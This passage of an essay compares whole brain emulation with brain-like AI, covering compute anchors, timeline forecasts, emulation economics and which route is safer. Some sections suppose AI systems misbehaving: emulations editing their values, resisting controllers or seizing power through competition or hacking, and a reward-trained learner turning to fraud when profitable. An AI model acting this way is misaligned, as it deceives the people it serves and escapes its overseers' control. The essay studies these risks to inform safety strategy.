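The genome anchor assumes that a machine has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, somewhat under 10⁹, and that training must find good values for them. Each trial is long, because evolution learns how good a genome is only from how an animal's life turns out. A simplified version allows one trial per number, 10⁸ seconds (about three years) per trial, and 10¹⁶ operations per second:

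10⁹ × 10⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10³³ operations.

The largest training run with a published estimate in 2025 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to the research institute Epoch AI. The table compares this total with the anchors.

| Anchor | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before her adjustment | 10²⁴ | 500 times less | – |
| Lifetime, after her adjustment | About 10²⁷ | Twice as much | 5% |
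| Genome | About 10³³ | 2 million times as much | 10% |
| Evolution | About 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times as much | 10% |

Most of the remaining weight went to estimates based on how much data artificial networks need as they grow.

If the figure for the brain is right, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 human brains perform between birth and adulthood. Any human ability that such a model still lacked would then have to be missing because of something other than a lack of computation. The model might need a better learning procedure, different experience or structure that people inherit. This is the best quantitative argument for the learning route. Repeating evolution's search might take 10⁴¹ operations, but if neuroscientists found the result of that search by studying brains, engineers would need only a lifetime's worth.

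The argument depends on the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes from a 2020 study by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy. He thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible. At 10¹⁷, a lifetime would take 10²⁶ operations, and Grok 4's training would have used only five times as many. If useful thought depends on finer detail in every synapse, 10¹⁸ operations per second might not be enough, and Grok 4's training would have used fewer operations than one lifetime.

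Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied that companies could already have afforded to train transformative AI by 2020. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes objects that companies couldn't have run an algorithm that nobody had discovered. He also argues that her 1,000-fold penalty for human engineering counts the inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into computer operations.

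Byrnes expects the right factor to be well below 1 once engineers have spent a few years improving the software. Suppose 30 neurons form a loop that produces a regular rhythm. An emulator has to simulate all 30 and their connections, but a programmer who knows what the loop is for can replace it with one line of code for a sine wave. He thinks it plausible (a probability above 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million. His estimate depends on assumptions he says he does not fully believe, including that human intelligence comes from an algorithm people could understand and that the algorithm differs fundamentally from today's networks.

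Byrnes compares the genome to source code, and his main objection to the genome anchor follows from this comparison. The calculation treats each byte of the genome like a weight that a computer must adjust through many trials. But a program's length is a poor guide to how many trials it takes to write, because programmers understand what they are doing and can test one part at a time. They also don't need to wait for the end of a simulated life to find out whether a change helped. OpenAI, for example, chose most of the settings for GPT-3 from smaller experiments and then, as far as Byrnes knows, did the full training run only once.

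In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the computation a machine needs depends on its algorithm, so the amount that nature used is a poor guide. This is the aeroplane argument again, and it is a persuasive reason not to treat the anchors as forecasts. But we can still use them to judge which explanations fit the evidence. For example, the progress of AI on fewer than 10²⁷ operations makes it hard to believe that advanced reasoning requires anything close to evolution's 10⁴¹.

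### Forecasts for human-level AI and for emulation

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 when she wrote the report, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. More recent forecasts vary widely, partly because they use different definitions.

| Forecast | Definition | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes several tests in one system | August 2028 |
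| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and about 1,900 people had answered its question about general AI. To count as general AI in that question, a system must pass a long conversation test and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The robot requirement may account for some of the four years between the two Metaculus dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating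 progress.

The Allen Institute estimates that a human brain emulation is "a few decades" away, which is about as far off as the latest of these dates. Less evidence supports the emulation estimate, because no team has yet emulated a mouse brain, while AI forecasters can extrapolate from many years of test results. On current forecasts, human-level AI will probably arrive before anyone can copy a human brain.

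The forecasts apply however the AI works, so a machine built on the brain's learning principles could still be the first to qualify. But if Metaculus's date of 2032 is right, there is little time to build one. Byrnes guesses that engineers would need three to six years to turn a newly discovered brain-like algorithm into a system they could train at full scale. Neuroscientists would then have to find the algorithm by 2029 at the latest, or by 2026 if the engineering takes six years, and they have not yet established how the cortex changes its own synapses.

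## Which route would be safer?

Which technology arrives first matters for safety, because the first human-level AI could influence everything people build after it. An emulation would start with goals copied from the person whose brain was scanned, whereas the builders of brain-like AI would have to supply its goals, or at least the rewards from which it learns them.

### The case for a copied person

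In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI. She says they would care about roughly what people care about, and human psychology would apply to them, so people could design suitable laws and workplaces before the first one ran. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that the vast majority of participants in a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. This is weak evidence, because the poll was informal and the participants had chosen to attend such a workshop.

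Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the safety of emulation, brain-like AI and AI that engineers devise from scratch. He thinks safety follows a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe, because brains are messy and it is hard to give them chosen goals. It becomes safer again only when the copy is close enough to include compassion and other human values. He places brain-like AI at the bottom of the curve. The curve illustrates his argument and is not based on data.

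Eth adds that people could choose someone intelligent and ethical to copy, and that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen the emulation. The first emulation would also be only about as capable as a person, and none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world. The brain's tangled structure would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly.

Emulations would probably go on to build more capable AI, so much of the case for them is that they would do this more safely than people would. Salamon imagines a country with a four-year lead over its rivals, like the one the United States had with the atomic bomb. If its emulations thought 1,000 times as fast as people, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures.

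Bostrom objects that this plan involves two dangerous transitions instead of one. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, sets out the considerations. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if people build advanced AI directly, e the risk from introducing emulations, and s the risk when emulations then build advanced AI. Emulation first is safer only if

1 − (1 − e)(1 − s) < r.

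Suppose, for illustration, that r is 30% and e is 5%. If s is 20%, the total risk is 24%, so emulation lowers the risk. If s is 27%, the total is almost 31%, so emulation raises it slightly. Bostrom thinks s would probably be lower than r, because emulations would already be fast and numerous when the new AI appeared, but he leaves the overall balance unclear.

### How a copy could go wrong

An emulation might be accurate enough to do a person's job before it was accurate enough to preserve their kindness. A company would soon notice if its emulated programmer could not program, but might take years to notice if she no longer felt guilt.

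Errors in plasticity are a particular worry. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong points out that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes can alter learning and emotions. Eth's assurance that brains tolerate small mistakes is therefore more convincing for a copied brain holding a conversation than for one learning over years. Psychiatric screening has a similar limit, because someone who has been honest for 50 years among equals has not shown how she would behave with a thousand copies of herself and nobody able to stop her.

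Emulations could also edit themselves. Eth expects them to avoid changes that would turn them into someone they did not want to be, but they could do that only if they foresaw the effects. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Each version would also judge the next by its own slightly altered values, so a series of acceptable changes could add up to one the original person would have rejected.

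Copies of an emulation share the faults of the original. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a safety plan, five independent reviewers would all miss it about 0.2% of the time, but five identical copies with the same information might all miss it nearly 30% of the time.

Whoever controls the computers running the copies would have unusual power. Salamon notes that they could save a copy at a moment of peak productivity and restart it whenever its mood changed, and that a dictator could use the same method to keep a copy's goals fixed. Rulers normally depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, but copies of one obedient person would probably comply. The copies might also take power themselves, by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. Safety therefore depends on who chooses the person to copy, as well as on whether that person is trustworthy. Eth expects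 public debate to favour ethical candidates, which assumes that the public has a say in the choice.

Emulations may be much slower than Salamon supposed. By the memo's estimate, a single emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could run at no more than about five times human speed, because all the chips have to exchange signals at every step. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would provide 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. Purpose-built hardware might run them faster. A low speed would also make it harder for emulations to take over, so it weakens some of the arguments on both sides.

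### Hanson's economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that if emulations became cheaper to employ than people, companies would copy the most productive workers until wages fell to roughly the cost of running a copy. Most emulations would descend from fewer than a thousand people. An emulation could copy itself for an afternoon's task, then end the copy or retire it to a slower computer. Typical emulations would think roughly 1,000 times as fast as people, and some perhaps a million times as fast. Humans could no longer earn a living by working, though those with investments could become rich.

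Hanson thinks emulations could make the economy grow extraordinarily fast. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. The shift to farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and the shift to industry about 140-fold. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, but two past cases are weak evidence for a third.

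Eth thinks Hanson's account has mixed implications for safety. Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and more law-abiding than most people today, and better at preparing for disasters. But employers would select emulations for profitability, and this could easily outweigh any preference for ethical people. Tougher competition might also tempt companies to skip precautions in a race to build more powerful AI. In the long run, competition could remove traits that people value if workers without them were more profitable.

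Hanson's economy can develop only if emulations become cheap well before other AI can do the same work. At $2 per chip per hour, the memo's 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, each hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000, about 40 times the hourly rate the author assumes for a senior professional. Hardware will get cheaper, but that will make other AI cheaper too. Given current AI forecasts, this economy is unlikely to develop before other AI can do the same work.

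### Could someone wrong an emulation?

The scan destroys the donor's brain, so even if the project succeeds, the donor dies, at least biologically. The emulation could then be harmed only if it has experiences. Many philosophers think the right pattern of causes and effects is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on. John Searle disagreed, arguing that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, think an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it ran a perfect brain model.

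Asking the emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because if it reproduces the causes of a person's speech, it will say yes either way.

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed that we assume any emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same consideration as a real mouse. He also pointed out that programmers could block an emulation's pain completely, which no drug does for an animal.

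His rule conflicts with many of the supposed safety advantages. Testing a copy repeatedly from the same starting point means erasing what it has just experienced, and confining it to a computer would be imprisonment. Early versions with faulty chemistry might suffer without anyone recognising it. Salamon concedes that moral objections might prevent the strictest forms of control. Respecting an emulation's rights would reduce people's control over it, but an emulation treated as equipment could have good reason to resist them.

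Brain-like AI raises similar questions, especially if its builders copy the circuits behind pain and distress. But they could leave out some of those circuits, and nobody would have to die to provide the design.

### A human way of learning with inhuman motives

Byrnes thinks the cortex learns while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply its rewards. His main safety concern is that if researchers work out the cortex's method first, they could build a very capable learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone, even if they wanted to. If a company rewarded such a system for increasing the company's bank balance, the system might learn that customers come back when it treats them well, and treat them well only until fraud became more profitable.

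Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to study the innate circuits first, especially those behind human social instincts, and to work out how the cortex works much later. He says the field is doing the opposite. Researchers with a talent for algorithms mostly study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where reward signals enter the learning system. Their work helps to explain how a reward changes behaviour, but not how the brain decides that a friend's smile is rewarding. Starting with the innate circuits is also harder, because the cortex repeats similar circuits while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of distinct ones.

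If his plan worked, Eth's curve would be misleading, because a machine could have some of the drives that make people care about one another without closely copying anyone's brain.

The plan could fail in several ways. Human social instincts include envy and spite as well as compassion, and builders may not be able to separate them. The instincts also evolved among people of roughly equal strength who needed one another, so the same rewards might produce a different character in a machine that could copy itself and needed nobody. People feel sympathy for dolls and cartoon characters, and artificial smiles might satisfy a machine with a similar circuit as much as real ones do. Finally, competitors could leave the drives out if including them reduced profits.

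Byrnes's account of the circuits is still a sketch. His concern about the order of discovery is better supported than his solution, because it assumes only that a learning method can work with many different rewards, as reinforcement learning programs already do.

A faithful emulation of a well-chosen person would probably start out safer than a brain-like AI with improvised rewards. But this compares a finished emulation with an unfinished AI design, and an emulation project would have to produce many inaccurate versions before a faithful one.

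### Would more money for brain mapping help?

In 2011 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day workshop on whether to speed up emulation. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes some of its conclusions. Participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. Their best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The most important tiebreaker was that doing so would probably bring superhuman AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. They acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had gathered their opinions.

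A reader pointed out that the same argument counts against accelerating AI built from scratch, and another participant agreed. Others disputed whether brain-like AI would come before emulation. One thought that a working model of a neuron is about as far from a mind as a transistor is. Someone replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence. Readers also disagreed about how much emulation would help if it came first. Fast emulations could spend thousands of subjective years on safety, but a rival's emulations could spend just as long building something dangerous.

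Interest in emulation revived as forecasters began to expect human-level AI sooner. The Foresight Institute (2023) held a workshop on whether a faster emulation programme could provide human-aligned software before unaligned AI arrived. It listed three conditions: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and speeding it up must not create other serious risks. The first condition now looks harder to meet than it did in 2023.

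Byrnes supports connectomics even though he wants research on the cortex to go slowly. He expects maps to reveal little about how the cortex learns but a lot about the innate circuits he wants to understand. He also sees a possible benefit for emulation. If a human brain had already been mapped when researchers worked out its algorithms, a careful group with luck and very good secrecy might have a few years in which only emulations existed.

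If Marblestone is right that the same maps would help explain how the cortex learns, connectomics is riskier by Byrnes's own reasoning. Funders could reduce the conflict by starting with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which both men want to map.

The forum essay that calls emulation research harmful by default argues the opposite. Its author would welcome a finished emulation but thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad. In a safe emulation, nearly all of the person's brain must be reproduced correctly, including whatever makes the person humane. An AI company needs only the parts that make its system more capable, and could take them from a project that later stalled. The work would be hard to keep secret because it would take many people many years. The author accepts that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but says this is because neuroscience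 has not progressed very far, and allows that connectomics might be an exception.

The 2026 memo's author thinks the danger is tiny, at least for a modest investment. An appendix, written mostly by the AI model Claude, estimates how much $100 million for emulation would hasten human-level AI. It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

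0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

Less and more generous assumptions give a range from 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is a judgement, based partly on how few recent advances in AI came from brain research. The calculation also assumes that money for emulation is no more useful to AI than other relevant neuroscience funding, which the essay's author disputes. If emulation money were ten times as useful, the result would be about eight days.

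A small average effect can also come from a small chance of a large one. The appendix considers a 20% chance per decade that a neuroscience discovery brings AI forward by five years, which raises the contribution from 3% to 10% and the average to 2.6 days. But a one-in-700 chance of losing five years has the same average effect, and people who think those years are vital for safety may not want to take that chance.

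The memo predicts that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and that emulation will come later. Even if advanced AI did the research, people or robots would still have to build microscopes, grow neurons and test the method on mice. The memo estimates that this would take at least six months, and more likely over a year.

On this view, emulation could still help if governments halted further AI development and used the pause to build emulations. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and earlier funding saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is about

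hΔ e^(−hT).

The author estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months out of 12. The formula then gives at most 0.9%, when h is one in 12, and the author uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. The chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful during it is put at 1%, and their benefit at a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 3 × 10⁻⁶,

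or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. Most of these inputs are guesses, and the result would be ten times as large if the 1% were 10%.

The essay and the memo both advise against funding emulation for the sake of AI safety, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. If partial results are powerful enough to be dangerous, the memo underestimates how much neuroscience can contribute to AI. If they are nearly useless to AI companies, the essay's main objection fails, leaving only the problem that emulation would arrive too late. Neither argument counts strongly against mapping the circuits behind human social instincts, which could be useful without a finished emulation if someone learns in time how to build those instincts into an AI.
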